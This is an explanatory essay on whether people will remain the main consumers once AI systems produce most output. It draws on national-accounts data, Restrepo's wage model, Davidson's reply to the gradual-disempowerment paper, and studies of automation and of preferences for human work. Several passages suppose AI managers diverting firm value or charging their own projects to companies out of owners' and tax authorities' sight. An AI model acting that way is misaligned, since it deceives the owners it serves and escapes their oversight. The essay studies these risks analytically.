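# Will humans keep a meaningful share of consumer spending once AI systems produce most wealth?

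## What the question means and how spending is measured

Households buy most of what a modern market economy produces, and they get most of the money to do so by working. Economists and AI researchers have begun to ask how this would change if AI systems did most productive work. Income would then flow to whoever owns the machines. People might remain the main customers, living on profits, dividends or payments from the state. Or firms might earn most of their revenue by selling one another chips, electricity and buildings for AI systems to use, with households as a minor market. The difference matters beyond economics because spending is one of the main ways ordinary people influence what firms make.

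Today, firms pay wages, workers spend them, and firms make more of whatever sells. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence to AI without any sudden takeover, illustrates this with a cup of coffee. Farmers, crop scientists, hauliers and baristas all help produce it, mostly for their own gain. They serve the drinker because the drinker has money, which comes mainly from the drinker's own work.

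### The circuit in figures

American consumer spending ran at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Personal Consumption Expenditures*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (FRED). That was roughly 68% of gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output, which was about $33 trillion. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), citing Commerce Department data. Gross domestic income is the total income earned from production, and in principle it equals GDP.

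The newspaper says workers are on track to receive less than half in 2026. That would be the first such year since 1929, not the first on record as the newspaper says, because the official annual series, FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, begins at 49.5% in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labour's share differently and also found a record low, announced in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

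Household consumption has risen as a share of GDP since 1970, while labour's share of income has fallen. Pay and benefits peaked at 58.4% of income in 1970, when household consumption was 60.3% of GDP. By 2024, pay and benefits had fallen to 51.4% in FRED's latest revision, while household consumption had risen to 67.9%, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*.

Part of the explanation is that households have other income and save little. In *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026), the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, attributed that month's rise in personal income mainly to pay, government social benefits and income from assets. It put the saving rate at 4.1% of after-tax income. By a rough calculation, pay and benefits of about $16 trillion before tax would cover a little under three-quarters of consumer spending.

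This history is only limited reassurance about a future without wages, because labour's share fell by seven points over those decades and has never fallen to zero. Much of the other income also depends indirectly on wages, since governments fund social benefits largely by taxing pay.

### Who can consume, by the rules of national accounting

The official US definition of GDP, given in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, is the market value of what "labor and property" in the country produce. Property alone will do. The output of a data centre that runs without a single employee counts in full. Statisticians then divide GDP according to the kind of final use, and the parts add up to the whole:

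Y = C + I + G + NX

Y is GDP. C is household consumption, which includes groceries, rent, medical care, haircuts and subscriptions. I is private investment, which includes the equipment, buildings and software that firms acquire, new homes, and changes in stocks of unsold goods. G is government spending, which according to BEA's *Visual Essay* (2026) includes both government consumption, such as a teacher's salary, and government investment, such as a new bridge. State pensions are not part of G and are instead counted in C when pensioners spend them. NX is exports minus imports. Imports are subtracted because C, I and G all include goods from abroad.

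The current boom in AI construction shows up in investment (I) and net exports (NX). In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, against 3.8% for consumer spending, as Rainey reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). Much of that equipment was imported, and an imported server from Taiwan, for example, adds to I but subtracts the same amount from NX. The economist James Hamilton therefore judged the net contribution to GDP "more modest" in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

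Under the System of National Accounts, the international standard for these statistics, only three kinds of buyer can make final consumption expenditure: households, the non-profit bodies that serve them (such as charities and churches) and governments. The US accounts count the non-profit bodies' consumption in C and government consumption in G. Companies cannot make final consumption expenditure, so whatever a company buys for its business counts as either an intermediate input, which it uses up in making its product, or an investment, which will help to produce later output.

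An AI system is not a household and has no legal standing to buy anything in its own name. Statisticians would attribute its purchases to the firm or person it acts for. If a company's AI agent rents an hour of processor time, that is an intermediate input of the company. If the agent orders a rack of servers, that is investment by the company. If a family's AI assistant orders the week's food, that is consumption by the family. The classification depends on the buyer and how the product is used, regardless of whether a person or an AI made the decision.

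By definition, humans will account for all consumer spending, even if it falls to one thousandth of total output. But the consumption share, which is consumer spending (C) divided by total output (Y), can change.

Even the consumption share could miss part of the change, because GDP leaves out intermediate inputs. In the BEA's wording, which DatasetIQ reproduces, GDP is the value of production "less the value of the goods and services used up in production". Suppose a firm spends 10 units on computing time for a project of its AI system, and the project yields nothing for sale. The computing provider's contribution to GDP rises by 10, and the firm's falls by 10. Total GDP doesn't change unless statisticians count the project as investment because it created software or research. AI systems could use a great deal of computing for their own ends in this way without lowering the consumption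 share. The spending would appear as lower profits for the firms that paid for it.

### Three measures that come apart

People who argue about humans' place in a future economy often mean different quantities. The consumption share is household consumption as a fraction of GDP. The human-directed share is the fraction of all spending that ultimately serves what people want, no matter who pays. It includes spending on a factory that will make bicycles in five years, and on a research laboratory that a pension fund finances for its members. The human share of wealth is the fraction of all assets that people own.

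An imaginary economy of 100 units shows how much they can differ. It has no foreign trade, and AI systems manage most of its companies.

| Final spending | Units | Part that serves what people want |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 20 | 20 |
| Government services | 10 | 10 |
| Investment in homes, clinics and factories for consumer goods | 25 | 25 |
| Investment in data centres for projects that no person asked for | 45 | 0 |
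| Total | 100 | 55 |

Suppose also that people hold 90% of all assets, mostly as company shares, and that trusts without human beneficiaries hold the rest. The consumption share is then 20%, the human-directed share 55% and the human share of wealth 90%. An optimist could cite the last figure and a pessimist the first, and both would be describing this economy accurately.

If the shareholders instead want the data centres, perhaps because they hope for cures for their diseases or larger fortunes for their grandchildren, the human-directed share rises from 55% to 100%. Household consumption is still 20 units and people still own 90% of the assets. The invoices are also the same, because they record that a company bought a server but not whose purpose it will serve. This is why no statistical office publishes a human-directed share.

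American history has a milder version of the same gap. In 1944 household consumption was only 48.4% of GDP, by FRED's figures, because the government was buying ships, aircraft and ammunition for the war. Few would say that Americans had lost control of their economy, since they had elected that government. In 1932, at the bottom of the Depression, the consumption share was 81.8% because investment had collapsed, but GDP had shrunk so much that households were still poor. A fall in the consumption share is therefore weak evidence that people are losing control of the economy, and a high share doesn't prove that they are doing well.

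A small share does not have to mean poverty. If the American economy grew a hundredfold and the consumption share fell from 68% to 2%, households would still consume about three times as much as they do now. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay well off but lose economic influence, and absolute disempowerment when they struggle to afford basic needs.

### Why wages may stop carrying income to people

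How spending is measured matters because workers may not keep receiving about half of national income as wages. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, makes the most explicit argument that they won't. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy that has developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the know-how to turn computing power into every kind of work that has economic value.

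The model starts from individual tasks. People or computers can do each task, and computers need α units of compute to do what a person does in an hour. The amount of work done on a task is L + Q/α, where L is hours of human labour and Q is the compute that the economy devotes to the task. Until computers can do a task, α is infinite and the amount of work done equals L.

Restrepo then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and its value rises without limit if it doesn't. His candidates include growing food, producing energy, science, logistics and policing. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming ever more expensive. Hospitality, crafts and literature may belong here, and Restrepo adds academic economics.

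Before AGI, people and machines multiply each other's value. More machinery makes the scarce human contribution worth more, so wages rise along with output. As compute grows, however, it pays to automate every bottleneck, because an economy that expanded some essential tasks and left others fixed would choke on the fixed ones. From that point on, an hour of human work is worth exactly the compute that it saves. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

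Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is now the economy's whole stock of compute, H is the compute that it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output that one unit of compute yields. Multiplication has turned into addition. Output is linear in compute, total wages are A × H, and labour's share of income is H/(Q + H).

Suppose A is 1 and H is 50. With 50 units of compute, output is 100 and workers receive half. With 450 units, output is 500 and they receive a tenth. With 4,950 units, output is 5,000 and they receive 1%. Total wages are 50 in every case. Workers remain useful because compute is scarce and their labour frees some of it for other uses, but their wages no longer grow with the economy. Supplementary work does not stop their share from falling, because a restaurant would replace a waiter whose wage rose above the cost of the compute that could do the job.

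Restrepo argues that total wages would end up at least as high as before AGI, since workers could otherwise withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they used to. When he assumes that AI systems also do scientific research, advancing technology multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation, so wages keep rising while labour's share tends to zero. Individual workers may fare much worse along the way. If compute is plentiful and only missing algorithms hold automation back, firms automate each task as soon as computers can do it, and the wage for a skill drops suddenly when computers become able to do the last task that depended on it. If compute is scarce, firms automate more gradually and wages move without sudden jumps.

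The result rests on strong assumptions. Every kind of work, including physical and social work, must eventually be possible with a finite amount of compute. Compute must grow without limit. Markets must be competitive, with each worker and each machine earning what it adds to output. The guarantee about total wages also requires that compute and human skill be the only scarce resources. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if workers in the AI-free zone would have to compete with AI systems for land or energy, though he thinks AGI would also help expand the supply of both.

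The theorem also describes a limit but gives no date for reaching it, and Restrepo's own figures suggest it is some way off. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, based on a 2023 estimate that is now too low, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, eight billion brains have between eighty thousand and eight million times the capacity of all computers. Better algorithms could narrow the gap even without more computers, by doing a person's work with far less computing than a brain performs. At his long-run ceiling for compute, 10⁵⁴ operations per second, human brainpower would be a negligible fraction of the total on any of these estimates.

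The conclusion changes if some essential task cannot be done with any finite amount of compute. By Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, the economy must then either stop growing or pay ever more for that task. Suppose output equals human work to the power of 0.2 multiplied by compute to the power of 0.8, a type of formula economists often assume. A thousandfold increase in compute alone then raises both output and wages about 250 times, and labour's share stays at 20% permanently.

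Labour's share of income holds up only if there is an essential task that AI can't do and that is hard to avoid. If the economy can work around the task fairly easily, wages for it will rise, but more slowly than output, and labour's share will still shrink. If there is no way around it, output stalls and the people who do the task collect most of the income.

Whether any such task exists is a matter of judgement. Restrepo doubts that the "human touch" qualifies. He imagines a therapist's patient who could instead have a tireless AI system as skilled as the best therapists, and asks whether the patient would insist on a person. Many patients might not. The argument is weaker where customers are paying partly for the presence of a person, as at a live concert, or where the law reserves a decision for a person. But concerts are supplementary in Restrepo's sense, so they could keep musicians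 in work without preventing a fall in labour's share of income. Courts, policing and government are better candidates for essential work, and the need for people there would depend more on what voters and legislators allow computers to do than on what computers can do.

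## The view that human owners will remain the main customers

Under Restrepo's theorem, wages become a negligible share of output, and the rest goes to whoever owns the compute. People own it today. If they still do once AI systems do the work, they will still be the ones spending the money, though most of it will no longer come from wages.

Tom Davidson makes this case most directly in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply to Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, and he describes the essay as rough notes after a couple of days' thought. He agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that people will no longer earn wages, but he doesn't see why people as a whole should lose influence as a result, since the income would reach them as profits instead. He concludes that "the human fraction stays constant."

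### The argument step by step

Laid out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. Whatever an economy produces and sells becomes somebody's income. A firm's takings go to its workers, suppliers, lenders and owners and to the state, and the suppliers divide their own takings in the same way.
2. Once AI systems do the work, wages make up little of that income. Nearly all of it goes to the owners of capital.
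3. The owners of capital are people by default. A company may hold the title to a data centre, but shareholders own the company, and an AI system cannot hold shares in its own name.
4. People therefore have the disposable income, meaning the money left over once the costs of production are paid.
5. Firms have to sell to those who have money to spend, either directly or through a chain of other firms. They therefore go on serving people.

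In the earlier example from Restrepo's model, workers' share of income falls from half to 1%. But the rest goes to the owners of compute, and if those owners are people, people receive all the income both before and after.

Economists disagree most about the second step. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) examines how strict the conditions are for labour's share to fall to zero. The conclusion holds whether or not it does, because any remaining wages are also human income.

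The argument is more about spending that humans direct than about the consumption share, so it would still hold if owners reinvested heavily, as long as the investments served purposes the owners had chosen.

### Derived demand for compute

Firms already spend huge sums on chips and data centres, and in an automated economy they would spend far more. In Davidson's view, this spending would not make machines the customers. Economists call demand for an input "derived demand" when buyers want it only because it helps make something else, as when bakers buy ovens to make the bread that people eat.

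A new drug is an example of how the chain could run in an economy without wages. Patients pay 100 units for the drug. The drug company has paid an AI company to discover and test it. The AI company rented computing time from a data-centre operator, which bought chips and electricity. For simplicity, the example assumes that the chipmaker and the power company have no suppliers.

| Firm | Receives | Pays to other firms | Keeps |
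|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| AI company | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Data-centre operator | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| Chipmaker | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Power company | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 240 | 140 | 100 |

Of the 240 units that the five firms take in, 140 come from other firms, and much of that pays for compute. But all the money originally comes from patients, and the orders for chips would stop if patients stopped buying the drug. The 100 units that the firms keep belong to their shareholders. A patient may be one of them, with a pension fund that holds the shares and a pension that pays for the drug, so the money can return to patients without anyone earning a wage.

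In practice, chips last for years and the operator must buy them before any patient has paid, so investment depends on a forecast of later sales. In a fast-growing economy, investment can grow faster than consumption for a long time.

A commenter on the essay objected that, by similar reasoning, monkeys would have had no need to worry about humans. Davidson answered that no part of the human economy exists to supply monkeys. He hoped that if people held all the disposable income, the economy would make chips only to the extent that chips helped people. This is a fair answer if people do hold the income, but whether they will is in dispute.

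### Why competition need not hand capital to AI systems

Kulveit and colleagues emphasize that competition would push firms to replace slow human workers and managers with AI systems. Davidson accepts that people will do almost none of the work or the decision-making, but he denies that competition also pushes them to give up ownership. A person can let AI systems make as much money as possible, without supervising them, and still own the proceeds.

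Suppose AI systems entirely run two shipping companies. A retired couple who never look at the accounts own one, and the founder of the other has signed its shares over to the AI system that manages it. The AI-owned company would not deliver containers faster or charge less because of who owns it. An owner who insisted on approving every route would put a company at a competitive disadvantage, but there is no obvious reason that an owner who only collects dividends would. A company that paid no dividends could reinvest more and grow faster, but human owners can also leave their profits in the business.

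Davidson sees other ways AI systems might come to own capital. People who work with them every day might start to empathise with them and favour giving them property. Lawmakers might also allow companies with no human owners, which he would oppose without strong evidence that the AI systems in charge had good aims. Some people already want to change the law, which currently allows only human owners. Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, interviewed the chief of staff of the AI company Mechanize about a blog post that argues for AI property rights.

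Davidson has two fallback arguments in case AI systems do earn money of their own. First, firms can make more compute quickly, so competition among AI systems might push their pay down to their running costs and leave them nothing to save. His critics dispute this. Second, if AI systems earned more than their running costs, governments could tax their income at more than 50% and give the money to people. People would then end up with most of the income even if AI systems earned all of it, provided that governments could find the income and collect the tax.

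### Some humans or most people

The human owners in this argument may be few. Davidson acknowledges that only a small fraction of people own significant capital and that economic power would become highly concentrated among them. He denies only that everyone would lose it. He can imagine all humans losing power even if researchers solve the technical problem of making AI systems do what people want, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong aims.

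*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives figures for current American wealth inequality. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, is about 0.75 for wealth overall and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, typically their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots.

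Suppose the richest tenth of a population owns 90% of all capital, and automation raises total income from 100 units to 1,000 while eliminating wages. The other nine-tenths used to receive 60 units, mostly in wages. They now receive 100 units, a tenth of the capital income. On average they are two-thirds better off, although those who own no capital have no income. Their share of spending power has fallen from 60% to 10%. Humans would still be the only customers, but the richest tenth would make up 90% of the market.

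People without capital would also find it hard to catch up. In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander sets out the argument that everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same rate of return. Each person's share of total wealth would then stay where it was when automation arrived. Alexander thinks voters may have little patience with "immortal unemployed plutocrats" and might well use taxes to change those shares.

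Income differences between countries could also become fixed. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing machines and know-how for their underused workers, but Trammell and Patel argue that this will stop working once machines can run without workers. Countries' relative incomes per person would then roughly follow the capital they started with. Minerals and land would help poor countries only a little, because natural resources account for about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of those in developing countries.

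Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that owners' spending will still reach other people as wages. The owners of AI systems would collect much of the extra income from automation, and buyers of cheap AI products would also gain. He expects both groups to spend much of the gain on things that people make or do, just as people today save time with Google and spend their money on restaurants and healthcare. Horses didn't benefit in this way when engines replaced them, because people spent most of the extra income on goods that horses couldn't provide.

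Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, shows how this could work even if people care only mildly about the human touch. Let K be the quantity of goods that machines provide and L the quantity that only people can provide, such as live performances. Suppose a consumer's satisfaction is

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide at most 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1. But a good's price depends on how much satisfaction one more of it adds, which falls sharply for machine-made goods as their quantity grows. If the quantity of human-made goods (L) stays at 1, workers receive about 9% of spending when the quantity of machine-made goods (K) is 1, about 52% when it is 5 and about 99% when it is 10.

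Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, because people keep inventing new things to buy. In an interview with Patel, he imagined a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict the effects of automation. They might have concluded that people would soon have all the yogurt, yurts and horses they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, other goods multiplied and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. People also have limited time, so a concert must compete with whatever else they could be doing. According to Trammell's essay, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in the sector come to less than 0.6%. He notes that even if labour's share did not fall, a few star performers might collect most of it.

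Tabarrok and Trammell disagree about what owners will buy, but both picture people as the buyers. Whether an owner buys a yacht built by robots or a ticket to hear a person sing, a human decides how the money is spent. But the singer earns money to spend as a customer only if people buy tickets.

The state is the remaining source of income for everyone else. Trammell and Ho, in an essay for the research group Epoch AI, warn that people with little savings could be unable to support themselves without government help. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, is less worried about poverty in the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Governments already redistribute a substantial part of output, and he expects output to grow by orders of magnitude. If a state that redistributes 20% of output kept doing so while output grew a hundredfold, its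 payments would be 20 times the country's current output.

People who lived on those payments would be very rich by present standards, but they would control only a fifth of income and would depend on the government's goodwill. Shulman thinks democracies would redistribute more than they do now, but he is less confident about dictatorships, whose rulers would no longer need people as soldiers or taxpayers. Oil money offers precedents for both outcomes. Norway and Alaska share it widely, while elsewhere small elites have stolen much of it.

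### Four premises

The case for human owners as the main customers depends on four premises, and the concentration of wealth refutes none of them.

1. Ownership stays human. This is largely true today, though foundations and charitable trusts already hold assets for a purpose and not for a particular person, and Trammell and Patel expect their share of income to grow. Property also depends on someone to enforce it. Alexander allows that AI could change the world so much that property relations lose their meaning, and Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, doubts that human property rights would survive.

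2. Title gives control. An owner who cannot follow what a business does has to trust the AI systems that run it. Davidson tests his own view with a scenario in which people can compete only by using AI systems that return a sliver of value to them and divert more than 99% to other ends. Those people might still own everything on paper. He calls the scenario coherent but thinks changes on that scale unlikely.

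3. Owners consume, or at least spend on something they want for its own sake. The chain of derived demand has to end somewhere, and it has no end if owners reinvest for ever merely to own more. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, considers a related case, in which automation moves income from workers who spend most of it to owners who already have nearly all they want.

4. AI systems have no spending of their own. They would not need wages or bank accounts to break this premise, since an AI manager could charge its own projects to the firm. When a commenter suggested that AI systems might blur the line between consumption and business costs in this way, Davidson agreed that it could tip the economy towards their preferences. He added that such spending would escape tax, which would weaken his own fallback of taxing what AI systems earn.

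## The view that producers cannot do without mass customers

Many critics of automation doubt that an economy could function if most of its income went to a few owners. On this view, firms that replace their workers with AI are getting rid of their own customers, so they will have to stop replacing workers or fail together.

### Reuther's question

Writers often illustrate the argument with a story about Henry Ford II, the head of the Ford Motor Company, and Walter Reuther, who led the American car workers' union. Ford shows Reuther around a newly automated factory and asks how Reuther will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy his cars.

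Reuther did tell a story like this, but not about Henry Ford II. Garson O'Toole of the website Quote Investigator looked for its origin, and Lighter (2014) reproduces his findings in *Quote in the News*. Reuther said the conversation took place in the early 1950s with an unnamed company official. The earliest evidence O'Toole found is connected with a union conference on automation in November 1954. So the only evidence that the exchange happened is Reuther's word, and Ford seems to have been added to the story later.

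At the time, the question was easy to answer because most car workers who lost their jobs could find others, and people in other industries bought cars too. It is harder to answer if AI replaces workers in every industry at once.

Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, revived this view in a July 2026 column, *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, which Senator Bernie Sanders reposted on his Senate website. Reich (2026) notes that companies struck about $3.2 trillion of AI deals in the first half of the year. He asks who will buy the resulting products once AI has destroyed millions of jobs, and reports that people in the industry "have no answer". He wants the state to share out the gains, and thinks the political will for that depends partly on AI executives realising how much they need customers with money.

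### Why firms would automate anyway

Executives could understand this and still lay people off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry in which every firm knows exactly how layoffs reduce spending. The firms still automate more than is good for their own profits.

Several identical firms sell the same product. Each decides what fraction of its jobs to give to AI, and all decide at the same moment. Automating a job saves the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI, but each further job is harder to hand over. Laid-off workers recover part of their pay through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend part of their income on the industry's product, while owners, in the basic version, spend nothing on it. The sales that the industry loses with each automated job are

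ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

where w is the wage, η the part of lost pay that workers recover and λ the part of their income that they spend on the product.

With the paper's illustrative values, scaled to a wage of 100, AI does the job for 30 and saves the firm 70. The laid-off worker recovers 30 of the lost wage and would have spent half of the other 70 on the industry's product, so the industry loses 35 in sales. Seven firms share the market equally, so the firm that made the layoff loses only 5 of the 35, and its rivals lose the other 30.

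Suppose the cost of automating a job rises steadily from 0 for the easiest to 100 for the hardest. Each firm saves 70 per automated job but loses 5 in sales, so it automates every job that costs less than 65, or 65% of its jobs. If the seven firms acted as one, they would count the full 35 they lose in sales between them and automate only 35%. Acting separately, they cut workers' income to about 55% of its old level, rather than 76%. The owners still gain from automation, but only about a quarter of what they would have gained by stopping at 35%.

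A firm that alone stopped automating at 35% would still suffer from its rivals' layoffs and would give up the savings they make. Automating 65% is its best choice whatever the others do, so every member of an agreement to hold back would have a reason to break it. A monopolist would stop at 35%, because it would bear all the lost sales itself. In the model, excess automation is therefore greatest in industries with many small competitors.

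The result is worse when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. Suppose AI costs 80 and every job is equally easy to automate. A firm saves 20 for each job it automates and loses only 5 in sales as a result, so every firm automates everything. But each firm also loses sales when the others automate, so it loses 35 in sales for every 20 it saves. All the firms would have earned more if none had automated.

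Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test several remedies. Applied to the first example, their formulas give these results:

| Policy | Jobs that firms automate | Level that would maximise joint profits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Equal cash payments to everyone | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| Retraining doubles the pay that workers recover, from 30 to 60 | 67% | 50% |
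| Tax of 30 on each automated job | 35% | 35% |

Cash payments and profit taxes change how much money firms and workers have, but not whether one more layoff is profitable. Profit-sharing returns a little of the lost spending to the firm. Retraining makes layoffs less harmful, so the gap narrows even though firms automate slightly more. Only the tax on automation closes the gap, because it charges each firm for the 30 in sales that its rivals lose.

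This is a good reason to doubt that firms will spare workers to keep customers, but much weaker evidence that automation must end in a slump. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a single industry, so they leave out the money that owners spend elsewhere. When they let owners buy the product too, the gap narrows but doesn't close. If owners spend half their profits on it, firms in the example would automate 61% of jobs. Output in the basic version also stays fixed while spending falls, so the price drops until everything is sold. The industry takes in less money but sells as many goods as before.

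The conflict between each firm's interest and the industry's can also disappear as AI improves. In the example, suppose that even the hardest job costs only 20 to hand over. Automating it saves 70, which is more than the combined 20 in handover costs and 35 in lost sales. The firms would therefore automate everything whether they acted separately or together. Their owners would come out ahead despite losing their workers' spending, but the workers would be worse off.

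### Who else can spend

When a firm stops paying a wage, the money becomes profit or a lower price that leaves buyers with more to spend on other things. Suppose automation moves 100 units from wages to profits. The owners spend 40 on themselves and put 35 into new machines, and the government takes 15 in tax and spends it. The owners save the remaining 10, and demand falls by that amount unless somebody borrows those savings and spends them.

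Central banks normally respond to such a shortfall by cutting interest rates, and governments by spending more or sending people money. Those responses can be too late or too small, as they were in the 1930s. But extra public spending is least likely to cause inflation when demand is short and cheap productive capacity is plentiful.

Rich households already do a large part of America's shopping, though economists disagree about how large. Moody's Analytics estimates that the top tenth by income accounted for 45.8% of consumer spending in 2025, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). The common claim that a tenth of Americans do half the spending comes from the firm's figure of 49.2% for mid-2025, calculated before it changed how it allows for taxes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys households, puts the share at 22.9% for 2024. *Have U.S. consumers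 gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich, 2026) describes an experimental official series that puts it at 25.7% for 2023, slightly less than in 2000.

The methods explain much of the difference. Moody's estimates what each income group saves and counts the rest of its after-tax income as spending, rather than observing purchases. The economist Antoine Levy objects that most estimates give the top tenth only 30% to 37% of after-tax income, and that people with high incomes save more, so their share of spending must be lower still. The BLS survey probably understates their share, since the richest people are the most reluctant to answer. Mark Zandi, the chief economist of Moody's, told Bloomberg that he "wouldn't die on the hill" of the 45% figure but would defend the upward trend. Pantheon Macroeconomics, however, finds that the wealthiest households' share has stayed near 40% for 25 years, as Axios' *NY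 Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026) reports.

Total sales can grow, at least for a while, even when most households are not buying more. Zandi estimates that the top fifth of U.S. households raised their spending by 4% after inflation in the year to early 2026, while the other four-fifths spent no more than before (reported in Pringle, 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*). Researchers at the New York Fed (2026) also attribute most of the recent growth in retail spending to high-income households.

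In *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, Dallas Fed researchers Hoham and Yang estimate that the top fifth's share of consumption rose from 53% in the 1990s to 57% since 2020. They also simulated how shocks would affect households like those of 1998 and 2022. A rise in unemployment from 4% to 6% reduced total consumption less in the more concentrated economy of 2022, while a year without returns on assets reduced it more. The differences were small, but they suggest that the economy now depends more on share prices and less on jobs.

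These figures are still a poor guide to an economy without wages. The studies rank households by income, and high incomes today come largely from work. In Hoham and Yang's data, the top fifth receive 60% of all earnings. Many of them are presumably doctors, lawyers, managers and programmers, whose pay AI would threaten along with everyone else's. The other four-fifths still account for at least 40% of spending on every estimate. American data show that a prosperous minority can account for most of the growth in spending, but not that owners alone could replace both the professionals and the mass market.

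An economy can evidently grow fast for decades while its households buy a modest and falling share of what it makes. China is the largest example of investment replacing consumption in this way. Household consumption fell from about half of Chinese GDP in the early 1980s to roughly 35% around 2010, while the economy grew by about 10% a year. It has since recovered only to about 40%, compared with 68% in America. Investment has been more than 40% of China's GDP since the mid-2000s.

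But Chinese households' wages and consumption were still rising quickly, though more slowly than output. Foreign households bought many of the goods, and exports exceeded a third of GDP in 2006. Much of the investment went into flats that developers expected families to buy, and the property slump that began in 2021 followed years of building more than buyers could absorb. China's experience shows that an economy can grow without a high consumption share, but it is little evidence about an economy in which most people have no income. It also shows the risk of investing for customers who never arrive. AI companies' spending on data centres could postpone a similar shortage of customers for years.

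### Whether people will pay for people

Ordinary people might also keep earning, and so remain customers, because buyers want a person to provide some things. The economist Alex Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, which he defined in the interview with Patel as goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. In *What will be scarce?*, he includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and live performance.

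Imas compares the coming change to the decline of farm work. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. As food became cheaper, people spent some of the savings on other things, and workers moved into manufacturing and services. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri in which rising incomes explain over three-quarters of such shifts and changes in relative prices explain the rest. If AI makes ordinary goods very cheap, he expects people to spend more of their money on whatever still needs a person. He notes that Starbucks has hired more baristas per store and reversed some of its automation after deciding that it had cut too much human contact.

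Imas argues that people would not tire of human services as they tire of food, because they enjoy having what others cannot. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, express this as a formula. An owner values a good at its ordinary value to them, plus a fraction α of the amount by which someone who lacks it would value it more than they do. Suppose a shirt has an ordinary value of 5 dollars to its owner and is worth 12 dollars to a neighbour who can't get one. If α is one half, the owner values the shirt at 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.50 dollars.

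Chicago Booth's *How Human Psychology Explains Exclusive Brands and Exclusionary Policies* describes an experiment in which 274 people who had just earned $15 could bid up to that amount for a T-shirt made for the study. In one group, the researchers barred some participants at random. In another, people could bid only if they signalled that they wanted the shirt, and in the third, anyone could bid. Average bids were highest in the first group. A further experiment used 95 people. Imas reports that willingness to pay roughly doubled when participants learned that others would be excluded.

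The shirts were the same for everyone, so these experiments measure a taste for exclusivity but not for human work. Imas connects the two in a newer study with Graelin Mandel. Participants bid for physical art prints, and the researchers varied how much AI involvement the description mentioned and whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and of AI-generated ones by 21%. Imas concludes that people regard anything made with AI as reproducible, however few copies exist.

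The essay doesn't state how many people took part. The percentages are premiums for rarity within each kind of art, so they don't show that buyers paid 44% more for human work than for AI work. A human-made print that sold for $50 as one of many would sell for $72 as the only copy. An AI-made print that started at $50 would rise to $60.50, but the percentages don't show whether the two kinds of print started at the same price.

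Other experiments suggest that the preference for human work is real but doesn't always affect what people will pay. *Beauty Is Human*, a 2026 paper, reviews studies in which participants rated the same paintings as less beautiful and less valuable when they were labelled as made by an AI. Because the paintings were identical, the premium for human work depends on what buyers believe, and human makers would need some way to prove their involvement. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by a person or by an AI. Readers thought less of the story with the AI label, but they were willing to pay and work just as much to finish it.

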